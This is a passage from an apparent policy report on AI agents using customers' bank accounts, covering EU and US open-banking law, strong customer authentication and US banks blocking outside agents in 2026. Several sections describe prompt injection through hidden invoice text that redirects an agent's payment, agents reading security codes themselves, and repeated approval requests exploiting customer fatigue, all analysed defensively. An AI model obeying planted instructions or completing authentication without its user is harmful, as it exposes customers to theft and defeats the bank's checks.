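European regulators also did not name an EU-wide data format for these interfaces. The Financial Data Exchange says this led to incompatible standards, which raised costs and slowed adoption. The group has an interest in saying so, because it wants US regulators to point companies towards standards like its own. But a firm that has to write different code for different banks does lose much of the benefit of an API.

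The EU's new Payment Services Regulation favours dedicated interfaces more strongly. The Commission's 2023 proposal, on which the November 2025 agreement builds, requires most banks to have one but no longer makes them keep a permanent fallback. If the interface fails, the bank must quickly offer an alternative, and outside firms can ask the regulator to let them access the bank through its customer pages. The regulation also gives customers a dashboard where they can see which firms have access and withdraw it. It lists obstacles that banks may not impose on firms, such as extra registration. The rules apply only after a transition period.

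#### Does an agent's operator need a licence?

PSD2 defines payment initiation broadly, as starting a payment order at the customer's request from an account held with another provider. An agent that runs in its operator's cloud, logs in to a customer's European bank account and pays her plumber appears to meet this definition. If it also combines her balances from several banks into one summary, it looks like an account-information service too. PSD2 exempts companies that only supply technology to payment firms, but it expressly excludes these two services from the exemption.

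An operator could argue that it needs no payment licence because it sells a general assistant that can use any website, and nobody expects a browser maker to hold a licence just because its browser can fill in a payment form. This argument is strongest for an extension in the customer's own Chrome, where she logs in herself and the payment request leaves from her laptop. It is weaker for a remote browser, especially if the operator stores her password and advertises bill payment. Even with the extension, the operator usually receives the contents of the bank's pages so that its model can read them. No European court or regulator appears to have settled whether such operators need a licence.

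An operator with a licence would gain a right of access, but it would have to identify itself in every session. The right covers only payment accounts, so an agent could not use it to compare a customer's mortgage with others or move money between savings accounts. Operators that don't want a licence can connect through an aggregator that has one. That would probably suit an AI company that wants to read accounts, though the aggregator would be responsible to the regulator for the service.

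### The United States and Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives US consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products, subject to rules from the CFPB. The agency published its first request for information on the subject in 2016, according to the timeline in the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights*, and finished the rule in October 2024.

The rule requires banks to provide data on credit cards and on accounts covered by Regulation E free of charge, through an interface for outside firms. An outside firm has to get the customer's express consent, renew it each year and limit what it collects, uses and shares. The rule also discourages scraping where a safer method exists. It doesn't require a licence, as Europe does, so a firm qualifies by following the rule's procedures.

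A bank and two banking associations sued over the rule, and by mid-2026 it was in "an extraordinary state of limbo", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). A federal court in Kentucky had barred the CFPB from enforcing it, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its powers, and an appeal was on hold while the CFPB rewrote the rule. The rewrite has been slow. The CFPB asked for comments in August 2025 and received about 13,900, according to Payments Dive. It first planned a quick interim rule, but Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reported in January that it had returned to the ordinary process, with a formal comment period.

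In early August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposed open-banking rule to the White House for a review that normally takes at most 90 days. The proposal was not yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts already expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue, depending on what the proposal says about fees.

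The court's order binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the old rule themselves, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Two matching bills in New York would create a similar right that covers more products and also small-business accounts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, and would bar banks from refusing scrapers access to the accounts of customers who didn't. If that bill passed and covered the operators of AI agents, a bank might have to admit an agent that logs in with a customer's password to read accounts.

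#### Who pays for access

The 2024 rule bans fees for the access it requires. Banks argue that secure interfaces are expensive to run and that the statute doesn't stop them from recovering reasonable costs. In summer 2025, JPMorgan told financial technology companies that it planned to charge them each time they accessed a customer's account data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees* (2025).

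The threat of fees may have helped save the rule in some form. The CFPB had joined the banks in asking the court to strike the rule down, but it changed course at the end of July. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by aggregators and financial technology firms, alarmed by the planned fees, was partly responsible.

FDATA, a trade body for aggregators, argues that fees would turn a legal right into a paid privilege and that no open-banking system allows them for data the customer has agreed to share. The second claim is broadly true of basic access in Europe, though banks there can charge for services beyond what the law requires. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) adds that fees would give small banks and financial technology firms less leverage. By June 2026, the CFPB reportedly intended to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests.

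A fee per request would affect agents more than budgeting apps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank answers one request per account each day for free and charges one cent for each additional request. An app that updates once a day pays nothing. An agent that checks the balance every hour makes 23 paid requests a day and pays about $84 a year. If the agent can log in to the website with the customer's password instead, it pays the bank nothing, so a high fee could push operators back to the method banks want to end.

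#### Is the operator a "representative"?

The Dodd-Frank Act's definition of "consumer" includes an agent, trustee or representative acting for the customer. AI software isn't an agent in the legal sense, but its operator might be one of the three. Under the 2024 rule, an outside firm qualifies as a representative if it follows the consent procedure and accepts limits on how it uses the data, and an AI company could do both.

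The CFPB has asked whether a representative should instead need fiduciary duties, such as care, loyalty and confidentiality. Many operators would hesitate to accept these because a duty of loyalty, for example, would rule out commissions that bias an agent's choice of savings account. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges argues that an AI agent does not work for the consumer at all. Hedges is a former chief data officer of Visa and wants banks to keep their customers, but the operators' conflict of interest is real.

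JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* argues that a narrower definition would shrink the group of firms with a right to data but not abolish it, because agents, trustees and some representatives would still qualify. Operators outside the group would depend on contracts with banks, as many aggregators already do. A customer using an extension in her own browser could say that she is requesting her own data and needs no representative, but her right to the data may not include a right to fetch it with any software she likes.

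#### The FDX standard

Market demand has moved faster than the law. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), founded in 2018, publishes a free standard that sets the format of the data and how customers give and withdraw consent. Carpenter counted 22 million consumer accounts using it in 2021. FDX reported more than 114 million customer connections in October 2025, about 50% more than a year earlier. In April 2026, it gave the same figure for accounts and began work on a standard for agents (Financial Data Exchange, 2026). Growth may have stalled, but FDX more likely reused its earlier count.

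Banks and the firms that use their data have to agree before FDX can change the standard. The CFPB's *Decision and Order*, which recognised FDX as a standard setter until January 2030, describes a board of 26 seats, with 12 for data providers, 12 for outside firms and two for non-commercial members such as consumer groups. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the votes, or 18 if everyone is present. Data providers and non-commercial members have 14 votes together, so they would still need four from the outside firms. This balance makes the standard more acceptable to everyone, but probably slower to change.

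### Where the precedent stops

Scraping has declined a great deal in the US without an enforceable ban. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) reports that scraping accounted for the vast majority of the account data customers shared a few years ago, but that token-based APIs carried about two-thirds by October 2025. Its members' surveys show that connections of all kinds grew by only about 17% in a year, while those on the FDX standard grew by 50%. If tokens make up two-thirds of connections as well as traffic, and nearly all token connections follow FDX, the total rose from about 146 million to 171 million while FDX connections rose from 76 million to 114 million. Connections using other methods would have fallen by about 13 million. These assumptions are rough, and some of the lost connections may have used banks' own non-standard APIs, but the figures suggest that some existing connections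 stopped scraping.

About a third of the traffic still relied on credentials seven years after the industry founded FDX. Just over 1,000 institutions and companies offered data through its standard, compared with more than 14,000 US financial institutions that Carpenter counted. Hundreds of companies had APIs that followed no open standard. The biggest banks are more likely to have interfaces, so relatively few providers can cover many accounts. FDX doesn't break down the remaining scraping by bank, but much of it presumably occurs where the app has no usable alternative. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reported in 2026 that many banks had made data-sharing deals despite the court's order, while others had put their plans on hold.

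Agents have followed this pattern too. According to Hedges, OpenAI and Plaid announced a partnership in May 2026 that lets ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and get advice based on real balances. OpenAI, a large operator, therefore already uses the safer route for reading accounts. Its cloud browser still logs in to websites as the customer, because a token that only gives access to her transactions can't be used to pay a bill.

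US open banking does little to help agents act on customers' accounts. Outside firms typically get read-only access, as Consumer Finance Monitor notes. The 2024 rule requires banks to share enough information for an outside firm to start a payment, such as account details the firm can use to collect money from the account through the ordinary payment network. But the rule leaves the payment itself to other law and gives the firm no way to instruct the bank to add a payee, move money into savings or cancel a standing payment. A customer who wants her agent to do these things has to let it use the bank's website.

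Europe's payment-initiation firms come closer, since they can instruct a customer's bank to pay a named person a specific amount. They still can't do most of what the customer can do on the bank's website, and she normally has to approve each payment with strong customer authentication, so an agent working overnight would have to wait for her.

Aggregators were also easier for banks to deal with because a bank could cover thousands of apps by reaching agreement with a handful of companies. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Muse might play the same role for agents. But Truist's Ward built working agents in about ten minutes, and a customer who runs her own agent has no company to sign a contract or obtain a certificate.

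Operators of AI agents may also be under less pressure to switch to APIs than aggregators were. A conventional scraper follows fixed instructions, so it can fail when a button moves or a column is renamed, and aggregators had to keep repairing their scrapers for thousands of sites. A browser agent interprets each page when it visits and can usually find a button that has moved. Its operator therefore has less reason to pay for an API, unless the API can do something the website can't or the bank blocks the agent from the website.

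## Strong customer authentication when the payer is an agent

In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally ask for fresh proof of identity before it sends an online payment, whether or not it has detected an agent. This rule, strong customer authentication (SCA), often requires the customer to act just before money leaves her account, which limits what an agent can do with her password. But lawmakers wrote the rule for human payers, and it protects her less if the agent can supply the proof itself or if she approves whatever the agent requests.

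### What the law requires

Strong customer authentication (SCA) comes from PSD2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). A bank must apply it when a customer accesses her payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. That last category probably includes changing the phone number that receives her security codes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed technical standards, and the UK keeps its own version.

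The customer must supply at least two elements from three categories: knowledge (something only she knows, such as a password), possession (something only she has, such as the phone that receives her codes), and inherence (something she is, such as her fingerprint or face). The elements must also be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not automatically get the other. Many people bank and receive codes on the same phone, so the bank must take extra precautions, such as running the sensitive software in a separate, protected part of the device.

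If the elements are correct, they produce an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. The customer may see it as six digits, or her banking app may send it without showing it. The bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures. It must also end an online session after at most five minutes without activity by the payer.

Under these last two rules, an agent that keeps trying an old password could lock the customer out of her account, and an agent that clicks something every few minutes could keep a session open while she sleeps, although its clicks are arguably not activity by the payer.

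### Dynamic linking

For remote payments, SCA must include dynamic linking, which ties the approval code to one amount and one payee. The bank must make the customer aware of both, and the code must stop working if either changes.

Suppose a customer in Dublin approves a payment of €240 to a plumber whose account number ends in 5178. In a simplified system, her phone and the bank share two secret numbers, 73,291 and 7,919, and the bank numbers this payment 305. The phone calculates

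code = (73,291 × amount + 7,919 × payee + payment number) mod 1,000,000

where "mod 1,000,000" means keeping the last six digits. The sum is 58,594,727, so the code is 594727. The bank does the same calculation on the payment order it is about to carry out and compares the results.

| Order the bank is about to carry out | Code the bank expects | Code from her phone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €240 to account 5178 | 594727 | 594727 | Paid |
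| €2,400 to account 5178 | 903287 | 594727 | Refused |
| €240 to account 9034 | 130391 | 594727 | Refused |

A criminal who alters the order after she approves it therefore gets nothing. Nor can he reuse the code for a second payment, because that payment would have a different number. (Real systems use a cryptographic function, since anyone who saw a few codes from this one could work out the secret numbers.)

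Dynamic linking does not compare the payment with what the customer told her agent. If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent enter account 9034 from the start, the bank asks her to approve €240 to account 9034, and her phone produces the correct code for that payment, 130391. Her only protection is to read the request. She will probably notice if it shows €2,400 and she remembers a bill for €240, but she is less likely to notice a wrong account, because few people know their plumber's account number.

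Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. This helps with the invoice, but the bank may show the warning on the page where the agent enters the order, and the customer may not see it. Repeating the warning in the approval request would show it to the customer.

### Which proofs an agent can supply

A stored password is the easiest authentication element for an agent to supply. Once the customer has shared it, it is no longer something only she knows. The European Commission's standards require banks to reduce the risk of a password's disclosure to unauthorised parties, but a bank can do little about a customer who shares hers on purpose. SCA then depends on the other element.

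A code sent to the customer's phone still involves her if she has to read it and pass it to the agent. If the agent can read her messages, it can complete the login or payment alone. A payment text normally states the amount and payee, as dynamic linking requires, but in this case only the agent reads it, so the payer is unaware of these details even though the bank sent them to the right phone.

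If an agent has a customer's password and can read her messages, the authentication elements are no longer independent, because anyone who hijacks the agent gets both. Codes sent by email are worse, because a mailbox often opens with just another password. A thief may then need only two things the customer knows and nothing she has. Banks could stop sending codes to places that agents commonly read, but they would need an alternative for customers without a smartphone, such as a small code generator.

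Passkeys are harder than passwords to hand over to an agent. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the customer's device or in her password manager, and she unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN to sign in. If the agent works in her own browser, she can unlock the passkey herself and let the agent continue. If it uses a remote browser, the login will often fail, because a passkey on a phone can usually be used to sign in on another computer only when that computer is within Bluetooth range. A bank that required passkeys would therefore keep out many remote agents without having to detect them, although an agent with access to a password manager that synchronises her passkeys might still get in.

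The bank's own app offers the strongest protection for payments. It can show the amount and payee on a screen that the agent did not fill in, then ask for the customer's fingerprint. An agent that can operate the customer's phone could press "approve", but it would still need the fingerprint. If the app accepts a PIN instead, an agent that knows the PIN could enter it.

Some banks use typing rhythm as an inherence factor, which the EBA accepted in 2019. An agent would usually fail this check because agents type very differently from people. The customer, who might never have noticed the check when she banked herself, would now have to confirm logins that used to go through without a prompt.

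SCA is strong when approval happens on a device the agent can't operate, but weak when the bank only receives characters that anyone could have typed. Both arrangements can formally meet the legal definition, so the strength of SCA depends partly on how each bank designs it.

### Approvals that nobody reads

A customer who pays a bill herself knows what she is approving because she has just typed in the details. When an agent fills in the form, the approval request reaches her without that context, often at a moment she did not choose. The habit of accepting such requests without reading them is called approval fatigue.

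Suppose an agent pays 15 bills a month in separate sessions, and the bank asks the customer for approval at login and again at payment. She gets 360 requests a year. If one is fraudulent, she has to catch it among 359 legitimate ones, after the agent's usual reliability has led her to stop checking.

Repeated requests make this worse. If the customer approves one request in five without reading it, an attacker who gets the agent to try the same payment three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming she treats each request separately. Repetition could also make her suspicious, which would lower the probability, or tire her into approving. In 2022, an intruder got into Uber's systems by repeatedly trying to log in as a contractor, who did not approve the first requests but eventually accepted one.

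SCA has reduced fraud overall, as the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank confirmed from data for 2022 to 2024. They also warned that banks need to adapt their security measures to new types of fraud. Hardly anyone used agents for payments in those years, so the data provide little evidence about them.

Banks could ask customers for approval less often and make each request harder to approve without thinking, for example by having the customer type the amount when the payee is new. The European Commission's standards also allow one approval for a batch of payments. An agent could prepare bills of €240, €95 and €65, and the customer could approve the €400 total once. The authentication code for a batch has to be specific to the total and the named payees, so software could perhaps raise the first payment to €300 and cut the last to €5 without invalidating the code, unless the bank also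 tied it to each payment's amount.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends limits on the action itself, including spending caps and a fresh confirmation before anything important. These limits work even if the bank can't tell that an agent is using the customer's session. The briefing also suggests reserving confirmations for important payments, so that customers have a reason to read them.

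### Paying while the customer is away

An agent that works overnight is useful only if some payments can go through without the customer's involvement. European law has several exemptions from SCA, and some payments fall outside the SCA requirement altogether. The table shows the main types of payment in both groups and what an agent could do with each.

| Route | What the customer does beforehand | What an agent could then do alone | Main limit |
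|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | Approves a list of payees | Pay anyone on the list | New payees need approval |
| Standing payments | Approves the first payment | Nothing, since the bank repeats the payment itself | Same amount, same payee |
| Own accounts | Logs in | Move money between her accounts | Both accounts at the same bank |
| Small payments | Logs in | Make payments of up to €30 | Approval again after a few payments |
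| Low-risk payments | Logs in | Make payments of up to €500 at some banks | Nothing unusual about the device, location or behaviour |
| Payments started by the payee | Approves a mandate | Little, since the payee collects | Only what the mandate covers |
| Delegated authentication | Approves each payment with another company | Prepare the payment | She still has to be there |

The exemptions in the first five rows are optional for the bank, so an agent can't demand them. A bank that skips SCA usually has to refund an unauthorised payment in full, which gives it a reason to use the exemptions carefully.

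#### Trusted payees

The trusted-payee exemption fits agents best. The customer approves a payee, such as her plumber, once through her bank, and the bank may then accept payments to him without asking her again. The exemption does not limit the amount, so an agent could still send €2,400 instead of €240, but the money would go to the plumber, who can return it.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a fraud that the list could prevent. A very small business lets an agent settle invoices under £1,000, and hidden text in one of them diverts the payment to a fraudster. In the UK today, this could happen only if the bank applied an exemption or the agent held the owner's proofs. If the bank exempted only payments to accounts on the trusted list, the owner would be asked to authenticate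 this payment, because the fraudster's account would not be on the list.

RUSI also notes that under UK rules a customer can consent to payments in advance, without approving each one. But consent and authentication are separate requirements. Even if a customer agreed in June to every invoice her agent pays in July, the bank must still apply SCA in July unless an exemption covers the payment. Most descriptions of agents that pay on their own under a general instruction omit this step.

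#### Other exemptions

Under the exemption for recurring payments, a standing payment of the same amount to the same payee, such as rent, needs approval only when the customer sets it up, changes it or makes the first payment. Customers have little need for an agent to make such payments, and the exemption does not cover bills that vary, such as a plumber's.

The exemption for a customer's own accounts would let an agent move idle money into savings without strong customer authentication, provided both accounts are at the same bank. But the better rate is often at another bank. The agent could use a different exemption to move the money there if the customer put her account at that bank on her list of trusted payees.

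Payments of up to €30 each are exempt from SCA. The bank must apply SCA again once earlier exempt payments total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit it uses. Read literally, this means a hijacked agent could send at most €130 or €180 before the bank had to ask the customer to authenticate. That loss is tolerable, but the exemption is too small to cover most bills.

For larger payments, a bank may skip strong authentication based on its own risk analysis if its fraud rate is low enough. The limit for bank transfers is €500 if fraud is at most 0.005% of their value. But the bank may not use this exemption if it sees unusual behaviour, an abnormal location or unusual information about the device. An agent in a remote browser will often show all three. An agent on the customer's own laptop might pass the risk analysis, especially if the bank doesn't monitor how visitors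 type and click.

Regulators can also exempt dedicated business payment systems from SCA if they consider them secure enough. This exemption lets treasury software pay suppliers overnight. It covers only legal persons, such as companies, and only systems that consumers cannot use.

#### Payments the payee starts

SCA applies when the payer starts a payment. It does not apply when an energy company collects a direct debit, or a streaming service charges a card, under a mandate the customer gave earlier. Setting up the mandate online may require SCA.

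Charges initiated by the merchant could cover some of what people want from agents. A customer could authorise a grocer to charge her card up to €100 a week and let her agent fill the basket. But it is doubtful that the law would treat the grocer as initiating the charge if the agent's click on "buy" triggered it. The agent acts for the payer, and the rule would mean little if a shop could avoid strong customer authentication by relabelling her purchases as its own charges.

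An agent's operator could instead collect money from her account under a mandate and pay the plumber itself. It would then hold and transfer customers' money, which normally requires a payment licence. The plumber's €240 would leave the operator's account, where SCA could apply again.

#### Delegated authentication

In delegated authentication, a bank lets another company check the customer's identity. A shop or digital wallet might ask for her fingerprint, and the bank would rely on the result. The bank remains responsible for meeting the law. The EU's forthcoming payment rules require an outsourcing agreement whenever a technical company provides and verifies the elements of strong customer authentication, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

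An agent's operator could take on the role of authenticating the customer, who could then approve payments inside ChatGPT or Muse without opening her bank's app. The operator would still have to check her identity, because the agent can't authenticate in her place. There is also a conflict of interest, because the same company would provide both the software that prepares the payment and the screen that shows it to her. If someone hijacked the agent, she would need to be sure that they hadn't also gained access to the approval screen.

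#### Reading the account

Customers need to approve account viewing far less often than payments. When the customer accesses her account directly, the bank may skip SCA if she sees only her balance or the last 90 days of transactions. It must still apply SCA the first time she does this, and again once more than 180 days have passed since she last completed it. The exemption does not cover older statements.

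The EBA has explained that if a licensed account-information firm fetches the same data, the bank must skip SCA within the same limits, unless it has documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent that works through such a firm should therefore face SCA only about twice a year. If the agent logs in with the customer's password instead, the bank can choose to require SCA more often. The UK went further in 2022. There, the account-information firm must confirm every 90 days that the customer still consents, and she doesn't normally have to authenticate with her bank again.

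### What will change in the EU

The Payment Services Regulation will replace most of PSD2's rules on payments. Ambassadors of the member states approved the agreed text on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still has to vote, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The chair of the responsible committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments.

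The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months later, or 27 months later for its rules on verifying payees. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected it to apply in the first half of 2028, assuming publication by the summer of 2026, but the EU did not publish it by then. If the EU published it on 1 February 2027, most of it would apply from late November 2028, and the payee rules from May 2029. Banks will have to handle agents under the current standards for about two more years.

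The new rules require the payer's bank to monitor each payment for fraud before carrying it out. A bank that can't show the payer it did so must refund her unless she acted fraudulently, so a correct approval code alone will no longer be enough to protect the bank. The bank may use the customer's typical behaviour, her device and the range of internet addresses used to access her account. The Council of the EU's text limits the payer's bank to a fixed list of data, which does not mention AI agents. Proof of an agent's identity might count as session or device data, but banks would benefit from an explicit answer.

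The Commission's 2023 proposal would also let both elements of SCA come from the same category if they were independent, so a phone and a security key, both things the customer has, would be enough. That could help banks move away from passwords, which are the easiest credentials for agents to hold. But it would also bar banks from requiring a smartphone for SCA, so some banks would have to keep using codes that an agent can read.

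The EBA will write the detailed standards, but appears to have made no public statement on AI agents so far. The closest is a factsheet of November 2025 on the EU's AI Act, in which it identified no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This was about whether the AI Act conflicts with banking law, so it should not reassure a bank that wants to know whether an agent may enter a customer's code. (The Euro Banking Association, an industry body with the same initials, has taken a position. The Euro Banking Association's *Agentic AI in Embedded Finance* (2026) recommends human checkpoints for critical decisions and explicit bounds on what agents may decide.)

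#### The EU digital identity wallet

The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app that lets people prove who they are, or single facts about themselves such as their age. Each member state must offer one by late December 2026. A year later, banks and other private companies that must use strong authentication to identify people online will have to accept it from any customer who asks to use it. It is less clear whether they will also have to accept it for approving each payment.

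For SCA, the wallet would work much like a good banking app. It keeps its keys on the customer's phone, where she controls and unlocks them herself, so an agent in a remote browser couldn't use it without her. But a customer who approves everything in her banking app will also do so in her wallet.

*EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that WE BUILD, a European wallet project, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, see the European Digital Identity (EUDI) Wallet as a basis for trusting AI agents. A customer could use the wallet to sign a statement of what her agent may do, and a bank could check who had signed it. Under present standards, however, a signed permission does not replace strong customer authentication when the agent later makes a payment.

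### The UK's plans

The UK may change its rules sooner, because it can act without the EU. The government plans to remove SCA requirements from the technical standards so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can put parts of them into its own rules and guidance. The aim is more agile and outcome-based regulation, according to a joint response from the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator. The FCA could then require banks to keep fraud low and leave more of the method to them.

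This would make it easier for banks to admit agents. A bank might let a customer approve a monthly limit and a list of payees once, then accept payments from her agent within those terms. But a bank could also more easily drop an approval step that would have caught a hijacked agent, so it would matter a lot who pays for the resulting losses.

In March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments need new or changed rules. Payment Expert (2026) took this as a sign that the FCA may rewrite payments regulation, but the FCA committed only to considering changes. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation, because SCA suits human payers and not agents that make many payments by themselves. SCA is inconvenient for such agents, but the step that makes it inconvenient also protects a customer whose agent has just read a malicious invoice.

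The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for firms that develop or deploy AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. The FCA therefore leaves that decision to each bank for now, and plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms and policymakers.

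Liang (2026) reported in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, the trade body for about 300 banks and other financial firms, called in October for clearer rules on digital verification. It pointed to unresolved questions about authorisation, delegation and liability. Its members have an interest in rules that move liability elsewhere, but they are right that SCA does not resolve delegation. A matching fingerprint shows that the customer approved this payment. A bank that wants to accept the next one without her approval can rely only on the SCA exemptions.

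### The United States

The US has no general rule like SCA for consumer payments. Regulation E determines who bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer, but it doesn't specify how the bank must authenticate the customer. Federal bank regulators' 2021 guidance recommends multifactor authentication, or controls of similar strength, where a bank's own risk assessment shows that a single factor is not enough. No US rule requires a bank to show the customer the amount and payee on a second device or to tie an authentication code to those details.

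An agent with an open session at a US bank may be able to pay a new payee without a further check if the bank's software detects nothing suspicious. Many banks send a code for large or unusual payments, but they have less reason to guard against an agent's mistakes than against theft, because the customer is more likely to bear the loss from a mistake.

Without a rule, US banks also have more freedom to design something better. A US bank could let a customer approve her agent once, for up to $500 a month to payees she has already used, without asking her again within that limit. A European bank would have to fit the same product into the exemptions, most plausibly the one for trusted payees, and add its own cap. US banks could also adopt dynamic linking, at least for new payees. It would protect customers from altered payments even if the bank never learned that an agent was involved.

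## Blocking outside agents

Strong customer authentication gives a European bank a chance to stop an agent's payment even if the bank never detects the agent. US banks face no such requirement, and in October 2026 several of them chose a blunter protection and refused to let outside agents log in at all.

### What each bank did

Press accounts disagree about which banks blocked agents, partly because reporters used "block", "restrict" and "limit" for the same decisions. The banks' own statements are clearer. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. A spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank was already blocking them for retail customers (Cohen, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, 2026). Citi said that it does not allow outside agents to log in to customers'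 accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms.

Bank of America was less definite. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, indicated that the bank was limiting agents' access while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorise, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 in *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026).

| Institution | First public word | Position on outside agents that log in as the customer | Reported by |
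|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October, earnings call | Blocks them for retail customers | Cohen |
| Bank of America | 14 October, interview | Limits their access to deposits until it has rules on liability | Albu |
| Charles Schwab | 15 October, earnings call | Blocks them | Cohen |
| Citi | By 17 October, statement | Does not allow them to log in or make transactions | 财联社 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October, unnamed sources | Blocks them | Mills |
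| Wells Fargo | By 21 November, notice of new account terms | Makes customers answer for them and reserves the right to block | 송, Faisal |

Morgan Stanley does not appear to have announced its block, but a source described it to Reuters, according to the report reprinted as *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026).

Wells Fargo's position has caused the most confusion. Mills listed it among the banks racing to contain the risks of agents, but not among those blocking or restricting them, and no public statement shows that it blocked agents in October. In November it told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Its agreement warns in capitals that customers use an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK", according to Faisal. A bank that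 blocked every agent would have less need for that warning, so Wells Fargo is best described as tolerating agents at the customer's own risk.

Data sharing continues under these restrictions. Citi's customers can still give certain open-banking providers read-only access, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab let authorised connections read balances. Schwab also lets AI models connect through a route it controls, where clients can trade but the models cannot move money.

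Meta's launch of Muse in September seems to have prompted the October announcements. Browser agents had been able to log in to banks since 2025, but Muse came from a company with billions of users and could store their passwords. Dimon named it as an example, along with Instinct, another personal agent. Before the banks reacted, investors who feared Muse had driven shares of Schwab and LPL Financial, which supports independent financial advisers, down more than 6% in a single session, Cohen reports.

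### How many agents the banks caught

Schwab appears to be the only one of these institutions that has said how often agents try to log in. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told advisers at a conference on 28 October that a particular agent might try "30, 40, 50 times" a week, and that Schwab blocks it. He concluded that few clients want to hand their credentials to agents.

Fifty attempts a week is tiny for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. They could come from far fewer than 50 clients, since an agent may try again after a refusal, as Muse did at OCBC. But the count also leaves out every agent that Schwab mistook for a client. The total number of attempts is the number blocked divided by the share detected. At a detection rate of 90%, 50 blocked attempts mean about 56 in all. At one in seven, the share of agents that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked in Wang and colleagues'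 test, they mean 350. Schwab's tools are presumably much better than free ones, and even 350 would support Wurster's view that demand was low in October. The count is weaker evidence of demand a year later, because Muse was only weeks old in October and clients who know that a login will fail have no reason to try.

Other firms' blocks let some agents through. Mills's sources described banks finding agents already operating inside accounts. A person in the industry told Reuters that when customers share their logins with agents, banks typically flag and block the transactions, which suggests that some agents get past the login page.

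A bank can refuse an agent at login, end its session later or hold a payment. Refusing it at login protects the customer most, because an agent that reaches the account pages can read her transactions even if it never makes a payment. But the bank has the least evidence then. According to Mills, some banks are also planning how they would secure accounts and restore customers' access the day after a serious incident, so they evidently don't expect their defences to hold every time.

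### Security, liability and missing money

Wurster said on the earnings call that letting agents log in was not a safe way for clients to reach Schwab. Blocking is a good response to this risk when an agent has the customer's password, since the bank has no other way to confine it to part of the account. The case for blocking is much weaker when the bank can confine the agent, as Schwab can through its own controlled route. Robinhood judged the risk differently, and since May it has let customers connect outside agents that trade and make card purchases without approval for each transaction.

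The security argument also applies to banks' own assistants, since any language model can be fooled. But a bank's assistant is probably safer because it does not need to read the customer's email or outside web pages, where a criminal would plant instructions.

Dimon added that there could be thousands of agents. No bank could vet them all before customers started using them, so it makes sense to refuse unknown agents for now. This reason would not justify refusing an agent the bank has already vetted.

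The liability argument for blocking agents has changed since October. Moynihan wanted to know who would pay for losses before letting agents move money, and in November several banks used their account terms to put the loss on the customer. If those terms settled who pays, banks would have one less reason to block agents. Citi kept its ban and also, as 송 reports, began treating whatever an agent with access does as the customer's own act. The two policies are consistent if Citi expects some agents to get past the ban. Having both also suggests that Citi is not relying on its terms alone, which is sensible because payment law leaves much of the risk with the bank.

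Moynihan also worried that a customer would come back and say an agent had moved money out of her account and she had no idea why or where it went. The bank can nearly always see the first account that received a payment, but not why the agent sent it or where an agent with access to several accounts moved the money next. A good record of the agent's instructions would help with both. Moynihan's own remedy was for a person to authorise money before it leaves the account. This is narrower than a block, since an agent could still prepare the payment for the customer to approve.

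### The deposits that earn nothing

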